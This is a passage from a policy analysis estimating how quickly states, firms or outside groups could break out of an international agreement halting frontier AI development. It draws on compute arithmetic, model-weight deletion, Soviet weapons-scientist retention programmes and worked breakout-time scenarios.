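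The dispute is over whether such gains would speed up further gains. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the research effort. Let ρ be the return on research, meaning that doubling cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2^ρ. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/ρ − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress keeps accelerating at ρ = 2, where each doubling takes about 70% as long as the last, and keeps slowing at ρ = 0.5, where each takes twice as long.

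Published estimates of ρ fall on both sides of 1. Ho argues that many are biased downward because they assume that software improves threefold a year, and upward because they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. He leans against a runaway but gives about a 15% chance that software improves 100,000-fold in a single year. Phil Trammell, in a report for Epoch AI, adds that the difficulty of dividing work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

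If chips are the bottleneck, AI assistance shortens an open breakout more than a secret one. A secret project has to split its few chips between running the AI assistants and testing their ideas, while a state that seizes its declared data centres has plenty for both.

Such assistance means that raising a capability ceiling shortens breakout time by more than the reduced distance alone suggests. Suppose a dangerous system is two years of unaided work beyond one ceiling and one year beyond a higher one. If models at the lower ceiling make research 1.5 times as fast and models at the higher one make it three times as fast, the work would take 16 months from the lower ceiling and four months from the higher one. Halving the distance cuts the time by three-quarters. These speeds are invented, but any agreement that raises its ceiling in steps, as Plan A does, would need faster detection of violations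 after each step.

### Deleting the strongest weights

Some advocates of a pause therefore want companies to delete their most capable models. Every violator would then have to start from a weaker model, without the best AI assistants. Deletion would delay a violator by at least the time needed to retrain the model. For a run the size of GPT-5's, that is about 15 days on 100,000 H100s or five months on 10,000. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, the same runs two years later would take about ten hours and four days. Deletion therefore works best against violators with few chips, and the delay shrinks over time unless the agreement also slows research.

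The choice of models would also become outdated quickly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led Epoch AI's index in mid-September 2026. By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, according to its *Our latest work*.

Deletion is harder to prove than to carry out. An inspector can watch a company wipe a disk but cannot show that no other copy exists in a backup, at a cloud provider or with a foreign intelligence service that stole one earlier. Deleting a model also doesn't delete the answers it has already written, and anyone who saved enough of them could still use them to train another model, a method called distillation.

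Weights are useful only when run on chips, so inspectors could instead check which models the monitored data centres are running. This check could miss some models under the MIRI draft, which leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Thirteen H100s have enough memory for a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. One copy on so few chips would run slowly as an assistant, but it would preserve the weights' value for a later breakout.

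Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese models that anyone can download. Nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Even if every company really deleted its closed models, violators would still have the best open model to start from, which by Epoch's averages is four months behind the best closed models in general ability and six or seven months behind in cyber skills.

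Each new open-weight release raises the minimum capability from which restrained states and firms could resume development. An agreement could stop further releases, and some companies may stop on their own, since Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed and Meta has wavered on open releases. Neither change would lower the minimum already reached when the agreement is signed.

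## Researchers left without their old work

A violator with chips and weights would still need people who can run a large training project. An agreement can put a data centre under guard, but the staff would keep their knowledge, and many would soon be looking for other work. Western governments dealt with a similar problem after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and its weapons scientists lost much of their pay.

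### Weapons scientists after the Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union had several hundred institutes that developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, estimates that these institutes had 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists, not counting thousands of junior scientists and technicians.

Many nuclear specialists lived in closed cities that were left off maps, with free housing and better food and pay than the surrounding regions. After the Soviet collapse, some went months without wages, according to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001). His surveys, summarised in Carnegie Endowment's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001), found that in five nuclear cities more than 62% of employees earned less than $50 a month, 58% of the experts had taken second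 jobs, and 14% wanted to work outside Russia. At three missile enterprises, 21% said they would work in another country's military complex. One respondent saw nothing wrong with this, saying "I will be working, not robbing or killing".

Other governments tried to hire these researchers. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests* reports that in October 1992 Russian security officers stopped more than 60 missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were about to leave for North Korea. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles* dates the arrests to summer 1993 and reports that American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials later concluded that some of the group reached North Korea anyway. The New York Times reported in 1998 that Iranian recruiters had offered former biological weapons scientists up to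 $5,000 a month.

Some scientists approached foreign governments themselves. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute, wrote in his memoir that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992.

Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few of the scientists had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. But nobody could count the exceptions. About 300 people from Biopreparat, the main Soviet biological weapons organisation, emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and American officials did not know how many others had gone to countries that worried them.

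### How the programmes worked

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It began funding research in 1994, and a Ukrainian counterpart in Kyiv followed a year later.

To get a grant, a team of scientists proposed peaceful research, such as work on cancer drugs or reactor safety. Their own government had to approve the proposal and certify that the senior members had worked on weapons. American officials and outside scientists then checked its scientific merit and looked for military uses. They turned down a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. They also recommended rejecting any project in which fewer than half of the scientists were senior weapons scientists.

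The centres paid the money directly into the scientists' personal bank accounts. A senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Twenty days of grant work therefore paid at least $400, while most employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month.

According to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*, more than 76,000 scientists had received $569.4 million in research grants by the end of 2017, or about $7,500 each over 23 years. The Kyiv centre was smaller, accounting for $45 million of the $328.5 million that the two centres had put into projects by March 2001, about half of it from the United States.

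In 1994 the US Energy Department started its own programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which matched institutes with American companies in the hope of creating permanent private jobs. By April 2007 the department claimed to have supported 16,770 people and helped create 2,790 jobs. The Nuclear Cities Initiative, a companion scheme to bring civilian employers to the closed cities, ended in 2006.

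Centre staff checked the research and American auditors checked the accounts, but both could see only the hours the grants paid for. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects spent four and a half months or less on them. In 2004, ISTC paid 27,104 people for work equal to 9,012 full-time years, an average of four months each. The project agreements did not allow auditors to track what the scientists did for the rest of the year. According to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, an earlier GAO review concluded that some scientists in the Energy Department's programme were still helping weapons programmes in Russia and other countries.

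### Whether the grants changed anything

The best evidence that Western grants made Russian scientists less willing to work for rogue states is a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists by Deborah Ball, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth would consider working in a state such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of a lecture by Ball, half of the sample had received Western grants, and 12% of these scientists would consider such a move, compared with 25% of those who had applied without success or had never applied. Grants from Russian sources made no such difference, according to the abstract of a conference paper also titled *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*

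With about 300 people in each half, a gap of 13 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but the grants may not have caused it. Scientists with good Western contacts were more likely to win grants and perhaps less interested in Pyongyang to begin with. The State Department's science centre programme also paid for the survey. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused the researchers access to its institutes, so the sample left out the people who knew most about bombs. The survey measured willingness to consider a job, and many people who would consider a job never take it. Surprisingly, scientists who had done weapons work were neither more nor less willing than the rest.

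GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) raised a separate doubt about whether the money reached weapons scientists at all. The auditors obtained complete payment records for 97 Energy Department projects. Of the 6,453 people paid, 54% claimed no weapons experience, and they received about $10 million of the $25 million paid out. Fifteen percent of all those paid, including some from that group, were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. One project proposed 27 staff and paid 152. Job figures were also weak. An institute credited with 350 new jobs could confirm no more than 160, most of them part-time.

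The department replied that its records for all projects showed a majority of participants had weapons experience. It gave little weight to what Russian institute staff said about their past when asked directly, and said that projects sometimes needed younger scientists to succeed and to attract the older ones. It also stood by its job numbers. The reply is partly persuasive, because former weapons scientists may have had good reasons to leave a form blank, and some laboratory officials told GAO that Russian law forbade asking about their backgrounds. But if the department could not check who had worked on weapons, its claim of a majority was uncertain for the same reason.

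By 2007 the danger had shrunk for reasons that had little to do with the grants. Russia's economy had grown by about 6% a year since 1998, and most of the institutes GAO visited were paying salaries regularly. The Energy Department had cut its estimate of the number of people at risk from 60,000 to about 35,000.

The grants also helped weapons institutes survive, as Russian institute leaders gratefully acknowledge in the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center*. A critic quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011) thought this probably cancelled out any good the Moscow centre had done. Another commentator credited the centre with creating a civilian research community almost from scratch, in a country where 85% of scientists had once worked in military laboratories. In the terms of an AI agreement, the programmes reduced the flow of skills to outsiders but preserved some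 of Russia's own latency.

### Danilenko, Khan and Libya

Vyacheslav Danilenko is the clearest suspected case of a Soviet weapons scientist helping another country. He worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, officially on making nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form when explosives detonate in a closed chamber. In 2011 the IAEA wrote that it had "strong indications" that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives, of the kind a nuclear weapon needs. Albright, Brannan and colleagues, in *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?*, judged that his work may have been important. *Old News*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the agency as saying that he also lectured on explosion physics.

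Danilenko denied helping to build a chamber for weapons tests. IPS defended him, arguing that Iran had a real nanodiamond programme and that he was a specialist in the field. The allegation and the defence could both be partly true, because the physics of shaping an explosion is useful for making both diamonds and bombs. An inspector who had read his contract and visited his laboratory might still not have known whether he was teaching diamond production or weapons work.

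Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had never been an unemployed weapons scientist, did far more damage than any known Soviet émigré. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor to a European enrichment company. He went home with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium. His network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The IR-1 centrifuges in the calculations for the Iran deal descend from one of his designs.

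Khan's customers had very different results. Iran had engineers who could slowly copy and improve the machines. Libya bought thousands of components and even a warhead design, but it lacked a skilled workforce and had produced almost nothing when it gave up the programme in 2003. Much of the equipment was still in crates.

In 2004 the Energy Department extended its programme to Libyan and Iraqi scientists. By May 2007, 97% of what it had spent on Libya had gone to its own US laboratories to manage and oversee the projects. The department answered that a legal cap of 35% on such spending applied to the whole programme, not to each country.

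Knowledge can also leave a country without its researchers emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argued that foreign students on Russian courses had become a bigger problem than emigration. In 1998 Russia closed a training programme for Iranians at a technical university in St Petersburg because of this risk.

### How AI researchers differ

Far fewer people know how to train a frontier model than knew how to build Soviet weapons. The DeepSeek-V3 report lists about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. The GPT-4 report lists about 280, and Meta's Llama 3 report lists more than 500. Most of OpenAI's several thousand employees do not train models. Perhaps several thousand people in the world have recent experience with large training runs.

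A small group is easier to list, pay and keep in touch with. Each departure also matters more, and MIRI expects that an outsider would gain disproportionately if even a few people moved there. Suppose that 5,000 people had the relevant skills and that 12% would consider working for an outsider, the share among surveyed Russian scientists who had received Western grants. That would be 600 people, or three teams the size of DeepSeek's. The survey did not cover AI researchers, and few of the 600 would go. But even if a programme worked as well as Ball and Gerber believe the Western grants did, it could still leave enough willing people for a serious project.

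Money would also influence these researchers differently. A grant of $20 a day meant a great deal in a closed city in 1995. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that such sums were for a handful of senior people. Researchers with savings on this scale won't need to sell their skills to feed their families, but they might sell them because they want to finish the work, dislike the agreement or believe that a rival will cheat. An agreement would also wipe out much of the value of their shares, which could turn some of them against it.

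These researchers already change employers often. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024, co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, joined the Chinese firm ByteDance in early 2025, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent later that year. But China doesn't depend on such hires. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the careers of people who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. American limits on travel would not affect those researchers.

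Most former AI developers could easily find civilian work. Some Soviet biological weapons specialists had skills with no peaceful use, but people who can train language models can also forecast supermarket demand or search for new medicines. This makes unemployment a smaller danger than it was in Russia, but it also makes suspicious work harder to recognise. A specialist hired to build a medical model in a country outside the agreement would be in much the same position as Danilenko was with his diamond work.

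These researchers could also help without travelling. Tikhonov's 2001 report warned that experts could already share what they knew by computer, fax or telephone from home. A missile engineer could give only limited help that way. AI researchers could give more, because they rarely see the chips they use, and a few hours of advice on why a run is failing could save a project weeks.

Emigration hardly matters for a breakout by a great power, because the government would recall its own researchers. Most of them would be living in the country, and a few hundred would be enough. The questions are how many would agree to return to the work and how many the government could compel. A firm that breaks the rules can't compel anyone, and its staff could leave or report it.

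### Rules that would follow the researchers

The "do-not-assist" rule in MIRI's draft would make it illegal for citizens and firms of member states to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or equip banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved to a country outside the agreement to continue such work would risk arrest. MIRI also wants governments to discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states, as the United States already does for some of its government scientists.

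Rules of this kind have precedents. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Within days ASML, which services its machines in Chinese factories, told its American employees to stop helping customers there. Earlier that year, Congress banned former intelligence staff from working for foreign governments for 30 months after leaving. These rules are fairly easy to enforce because it is clear whether an employer has someone on its staff. The MIRI draft would be harder to enforce against an unpaid adviser or an anonymous paper.

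The civil-liberties objection is strongest for publication, since nearly all AI research consists of text and code. In 1979 an American judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. A ban on AI papers could fail in the same way, and in the United States it would first face a constitutional challenge. Scher and colleagues reply that their restrictions are narrow and cover only research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification. But MIRI would let the agreement's technical body change the definition of restricted research at once if delay posed a security risk, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the governing council objected. A researcher's lawful project could become a crime in the middle of an experiment.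 A grace period and written advance rulings would remove much of this unfairness but slow the response.

Travel limits raise a similar problem. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to leave any country, except where national security requires restrictions. Governments could stretch that exception to keep critics as well as experts from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, even though no agreement was in place. Defenders of travel limits can point to the Russian survey, in which most respondents favoured controls on weapons researchers working abroad, but those respondents had lived through the 1990s and knew what the controls were for. AI researchers disagree about whether their work is dangerous, and rules that half of them consider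 absurd would be hard to enforce.

MIRI proposes interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside selected organisations. Interviews went badly in Iraq, where many scientists in 2002 and 2003 refused to meet UN inspectors without a government minder or a tape recorder. American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but found no stockpiles after the invasion. An interview regime would need an agreed way to treat refusals, because otherwise frightened people with nothing to hide could set off a crisis.

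Whistleblowers may be more useful, because a large training project needs many people. If a secret project had 200 staff, and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, it would have about a 13% chance of staying secret for one year and 2% for two. The 1% is invented, and Soviet history suggests that a police state can make the real chance very low. Tens of thousands of Soviet staff worked on biological weapons after the treaty banning them took effect in 1975, yet the West got no detailed account from a senior insider until Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989.

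Protecting whistleblowers could raise the odds that they report cheating. A California law in force since January 2026 shields employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. It would do little for someone who told a foreign inspector that their own government was cheating, because most countries would prosecute that as espionage. MIRI therefore proposes asylum. But asylum would not protect relatives left behind, and a state preparing a sneakout would probably choose staff with families.

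Funded placements in safer research are the closest equivalent to the science centres, and MIRI notes that they would also make former developers more expensive for an outsider to hire. Assuming each placement costs $1 million a year, placing 5,000 people would cost $5 billion a year, nearly nine times what ISTC paid in research grants over 23 years. The same money would buy about 160,000 H100s at 2025 prices, so the programme would cost little compared with the hardware it helps to control. Payroll records and published credits would also make it easier than it was in Russia to establish who qualified.

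Whether placements lengthen breakout time depends on what people do in them. A laboratory where many former frontier researchers train medium-sized models could restart frontier work easily, because the team would stay intact, as some Russian institutes did through the 1990s. Scattering the researchers among universities and hospitals would delay a restart more, but it would also make them harder to keep in touch with and might make it easier for them to advise an outsider unnoticed. Restrained governments should prefer dispersal if they worry mostly about each other, but if they worry mostly about outsiders, they should prefer to keep the researchers together where inspectors can meet them. Firms might also ask to keep them together, as insurance in case frontier development resumes.

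### How long the skills would last

Skills that nobody uses can disappear even from well-funded organisations. American factories made Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads, until 1989. When the government needed more in 2000, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. Production did not resume until 2008.

AI developers would start from a better position. They would keep their code, training logs and models, and engineers who run inference for the public would still be operating large clusters. Developers could lose their judgement about very large runs, such as the ability to recognise early that a run is becoming unstable or to predict which small-scale results will fail at scale. After a year's pause, a team with its records intact would probably need a few weeks of trial runs to recover that judgement. After ten years it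 might need several months or more, though nobody has the evidence to be precise.

Researchers leaving the field would matter less than researchers getting out of practice. If a tenth of those remaining left for good each year, a pool of 5,000 experienced researchers would take about 30 years to shrink to 200. Their knowledge would also go out of date more slowly under a halt than it does now. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had barred some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year after leaving, which makes sense only if much of what they know loses its value within a year. If nobody were developing better methods, the old ones would still be the best available when the team came back.

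The history of xAI gives a rough upper limit on breakout time for an actor that has skilled people but must build everything else. Elon Musk announced the company in July 2023 with about a dozen experienced researchers, and 19 months later it released Grok 3, one of the strongest models of its time. A restrained firm that had kept its code and data centres could restart much faster, even if it had to rehire half of its staff.

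## Estimating breakout time for a given actor

A violator that has lost its chips, power, staff, code or data has to recover them before it can train anything. Adding up the time for each would overstate the total, because much of the work can happen at once. Engineers can wire up a data centre while managers call former colleagues and someone checks that the old training data is still readable. The training itself has a fixed order, with experiments first, then the main run, then further training. So a rough estimate is

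breakout time = longest preparation + experiments + main run + further training

Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path. Suppose a state needs 12 months to assemble its chips and, in parallel, three months to reassemble its staff. Scattering the researchers so that reassembling them takes six months would not delay the state. Making the chips take 15 months would delay it by three months. If reassembling the staff took 18 months, that step would determine the breakout time, and delaying the chips by a few more months would have no effect.

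The stages of a real project overlap more than the formula allows. Experiments can start on the first chips to arrive, and engineers can prepare tasks for reinforcement learning during the main run. This overlap saves time when people are the constraint, but much less when chips are, because a chip running an experiment is not available for the main run.

Some preparation may also take place before the breakout period begins. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers who expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing for a larger effort.

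### Three worked cases

All three cases end with a new model whose main training run takes 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4. The calculation is the same as in the earlier chip estimates, with H100s running at half of peak speed. The low figures assume that experiments and further training each take a quarter as much compute as the main run. The high figures assume that further training takes as much compute as the main run and experiments take twice as much.

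| Months | Paused firm, 500,000 chips | State with 100,000 uncounted chips | State that lost its data centres, 200,000 new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest preparation | 0.2–1 | 3–12 | 12–120 |
| Experiments | 0.4–3.1 | 1.9–15.3 | 1–7.7 |
| Main run | 1.5 | 7.7–11.5 | 3.8 |
| Further training | 0.4–1.5 | 1.9–7.7 | 1–3.8 |
| Total | 2.5–7.1 | 14.5–46.5 | 17.8–135 |

The decimals are there so that the columns add up. None of these figures is accurate to a tenth of a month.

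The paused firm keeps its staff, chips, code and weights, and needs a week to a month to clear other work off the chips and test them. Nearly all of its breakout time is computation, so the estimate goes out of date as the firm buys hardware. With a million chips instead of 500,000, the range would fall to about six weeks to four months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the same effect during a pause, with catch-up time shrinking towards zero as installed compute grows, while the visible capability gap stays the same. If the agreement forbade further training of the firm's existing model, the firm could skip the main run and might finish in a month.

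Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China through 2025 is almost three times the number of uncounted chips this state is assumed to have. The low case assumes that the chips can work together after three months. In the high case, this takes a year, and the state runs the main training across eight sites, which needs 1.5 times as much compute. One reader of Plan A, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, believed that most GPUs break after about five years of use. If so, even the high case would finish before most of the chips had failed, though the failures would slow it somewhat.

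The third state has no large data centres or AI chips, but it still has its archived code and weights, and its researchers live in the country. The low figure assumes that its advanced chip factories kept working on other products and could supply 200,000 H100-equivalents within a year, while the state built a data centre to house them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites a record construction time of about four months for a frontier data centre, and 12 months for the fastest planned construction of one drawing a gigawatt. This state would need only about 200 megawatts, but finishing the building early would not shorten its breakout time because the chips would still be in production.

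The high figure assumes that the agreement also scrapped the factories, and uses the rough decade for rebuilding the industry. In the discussion of Plan A, a reader who favours dismantling the chip supply chain guessed that rebuilding it and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. Another reader cited China's attempt to build its own EUV machine, which by his estimate began around 2019. According to press reports he cited, a team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in 2025, and the government wants working chips from it by 2028. Meeting that target would mean the effort took about nine years, in a country that had a large chip industry and could still buy from suppliers. A violator starting from scratch would therefore probably need more than a decade.

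In that high case, training takes 15 months out of more than 11 years, so the state's skill in training has little effect on the total. But if the same state had also kept 100,000 chips that nobody counted, it would not have to wait for factories and could finish in under four years. One of Plan A's authors raised the risk of hidden chips with the reader who wanted to dismantle the supply chain.

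### What companies have managed

OpenAI has given the quickest example of a restart. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. These dates show when OpenAI chose to go ahead, not how long its engineers needed to reach full speed. They fit the assumption that a firm with everything in place needs days or weeks of preparation, but they are little evidence of how long a restart would take after a pause of several years.

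xAI offers a better test of the arithmetic. It switched on its Memphis cluster with 100,000 H100s in July 2024, doubled the cluster over the following months, and released Grok 3 in February 2025, about seven months after the start. Outside estimates put the training at somewhere near 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With 150,000 chips on average, the method used in the table gives between four and ten months. The agreement is encouraging, although xAI was not starting cold, since it had already trained two generations of Grok elsewhere.

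Meta kept its chips but had to rebuild its team. After a disappointing response to its Llama 4 models, it hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, in June 2025 and formed a new laboratory under him at the end of that month. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months later. That is two months longer than the high figure for the paused firm, which kept its staff. The time needed to assemble a new team might explain the difference, but a larger training run could explain it equally well, and Meta has not published the compute used for Muse Spark.

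xAI and Meta could recruit and buy hardware openly, which a violator under sanctions could not. But a government could commandeer power and chips that the two companies had to negotiate for. The examples are also biased towards speed because both efforts produced a competitive model. Several well-funded start-ups from the same years never reached the frontier, so they have no build time to record.

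### Plan A's secret project

The AI Futures Project has worked out one such estimate in far more detail. In a branch of Plan A, China runs a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, about half of which are used for AI research and development. The agreement takes full effect in early 2030. According to one reader, the branch implies that the project would reach "TED-AI" (AI that beats top human experts at practically every cognitive task) in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. An author who replied did not dispute the dates.

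The branch's 500,000 chips are a sixth of the number in *Introducing Plan A*, whose 1.5% would be three million chips in that world. The group's modelling gives China an 80% chance of being able to divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 1.5% is just above that range, and the branch's share is near the bottom of it. Both projects have an estimated time of more than a decade, which is odd given the difference in chips.

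The reader's main objection was that a secret project should not need more than ten years to do about one year of work. In a companion scenario where nobody slows down, the leaders reach superintelligence in 2031, so the agreement stops them about a year short. The reader added that Plan A would also require laboratories to publish their methods, which should make a secret project faster.

The author replied that compute drives much of the progress and that the secret project would have far less of it. On published methods, Plan A relies on more compute for progress and holds back better algorithms, and one of the main reasons is to reduce what leaks. The group also argues that some improvements are hard to copy, such as big collections of training tasks or methods that work only at enormous scale.

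Some arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Another of the group's replies put a secret project's compute at about a thirtieth of what the leading laboratories had before the deal. Suppose progress is proportional to compute, so that one year of the leaders' work would take the project 30 years with fixed methods. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of r each year, and the project can use all of them, it needs t years, where

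(r^t − 1) ÷ ln r = 30

| Yearly fall in compute needed (r) | Time for the secret project |
|---|---|
| none | 30 years |
| 1.1 | 14 years |
| 1.2 | 10 years |
| 1.7 | 5 years |
| 3 | 3 years |

The group's figure of 14 years therefore implies that the methods available to the secret project improve by about 10% a year. This calculation is a crude stand-in for the group's model, but it suggests that the long delay depends on Plan A almost stopping the spread of better methods. The lowest widely used estimate of current progress is r = 3. One reader, after considering how understaffed regulators would handle many competing complaints, doubted that they could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. Halving the rate on a logarithmic scale gives r of about 1.7, and the project would then finish in about 2035, five years before Plan A's scheduled handover to superintelligence.

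The proportionality assumption, by contrast, probably makes the estimates too long. A laboratory with a thirtieth of the chips is unlikely to be 30 times slower, since its researchers can choose their experiments more carefully, and any less-than-proportional slowdown would shorten the time in every row of the table. The group's reply about uncopied methods would lengthen those times. A podcast host who had interviewed one member of the group said the member agreed that slowing algorithmic progress has to come mostly from regulation, not from transparency alone. The estimate therefore depends mainly on whether the reader's doubt about regulators is justified.

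The reader also worried that China would insist on catching up with the American frontier before it signed, so a collapse of the deal would leave the United States without its lead. The author answered that by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring would make everyone confident that no secret project existed. He added that a project of this size would very likely come to light even without them, though he was less sure of that. The answer does not cover the early 2030s, when those tools would still be unproven. From its modelling, the group estimates around a 10% chance that a secret project reaches TED-AI undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal itself has dissolved or badly decayed by then.

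### What widens the range

The low totals assume that every step goes well, and the high totals assume that every step goes badly. Good luck on one step would often offset bad luck on another, so the extremes are less likely than they look. But some problems would slow every step at once. For example, a team that had lost its judgement about large runs would choose poor experiments and then botch the main run.

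Methods that need less compute would shorten some estimates far more than others. If the compute needed fell to a third of its original level during the year the state with uncounted chips spent preparing, its remaining 34 months of work would shrink to under 12, and its high estimate would fall from nearly four years to two. The same improvement would barely help the state without chip factories, because it spends a decade waiting for hardware.

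A much more efficient kind of AI could invalidate all three estimates. A commenter on Plan A thought researchers would probably find a learning algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and so wanted limits on publishing such research. The AI Futures Project thinks such jumps are rare at low levels of compute, and that the long failure to build brain-like AI is some evidence that it is hard to build. Nobody can reliably quantify this risk, so a breakout estimate has to leave it out of the calculation and mention it as a caveat.

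The biggest uncertainty is how much AI will speed up the development of new models, because the speedup compounds from one model to the next. The worked cases end with a single new model. If the dangerous capability is three models away, an actor prepares only once but has to repeat the experiments, main run and further training for each model. The table compares a case in which each new model halves the time needed to make its successor with one in which AI gives no such help.

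| Months | One new model | Three, each halving the time for the next | Three, with no speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused firm | 2.5–7 | 4–12 | 7–19 |
| State with uncounted chips | 14–47 | 23–72 | 38–116 |
| State that lost its data centres | 18–135 | 22–147 | 29–166 |

For the paused firm, uncertainty about feedback and the number of models widens the range from 2.5–7 months to 2.5–19 months. For the state with uncounted chips, the top of the range rises from under four years to almost ten. The halving is an invented figure and a demanding assumption. Computation takes up most of the time in these cases, so AI assistants that only wrote code faster would save little. To halve the time, they would have to get the same result with half the compute, on top of any increase in the size of the next model.

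## States, firms and open groups outside the agreement

The worked cases all start from an actor that has stopped, but an outsider keeps going, so the relevant measure is how long it would take to catch up. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

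Both estimates rely on national comparisons by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, so they reflect the gaps between models that companies had released by 2025. The six-month estimate is plausible, since Epoch AI later found that the best open models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The estimate of a couple of years is less certain, because countries in third place have kept up partly by buying American chips, downloading other countries' models and hiring people who trained elsewhere, and an agreement would cut off much of this. A follower that caught up would also only reach the point where the leaders stopped, and Scher and colleagues say the time from there to superintelligence is unclear.

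### States that stay out or withdraw

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If those shares hold for the whole stock of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, all other countries together have about 3.6 million. A state that controlled 100,000 of them could finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about four months, so several of these countries may have enough hardware for a run of that size.

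A state can host chips without having secure control of them. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and companies can build data centres outside their home countries. A permissive government could seize a foreign-owned data centre, but it would lose the owner's engineers, spare parts and software updates.

A state with few chips would have to buy them, and sellers can currently choose their customers. CNAS (2026) finds that chip production has become the main limit on building AI data centres and that new capacity takes years to add, which gives Washington more leverage over buyers. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Such buyers' share of world compute may grow. Europe 2031's *Compute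 Forecast* projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold about 11% by 2031, twice Europe's share, though this depends on data centres that have not yet been built.

A state that joins and later leaves could be more dangerous than one that never signs, because members can buy chips freely. Scher and colleagues would let members trade AI chips by default but require the leading powers to agree unanimously to any sale of chipmaking equipment. They worry that a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. A departing state would have to use its 12 months' notice to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let China and the United States shut down each other's chips, but leave them out of their draft agreement.

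### China inside or outside

China is the only country outside the American supply network that makes AI chips on any scale. Epoch AI expects its largest producer, Huawei, to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for about 99 times the output. Smuggling in ten times China's own supply of memory would raise Huawei only to about 11% of Nvidia's level.

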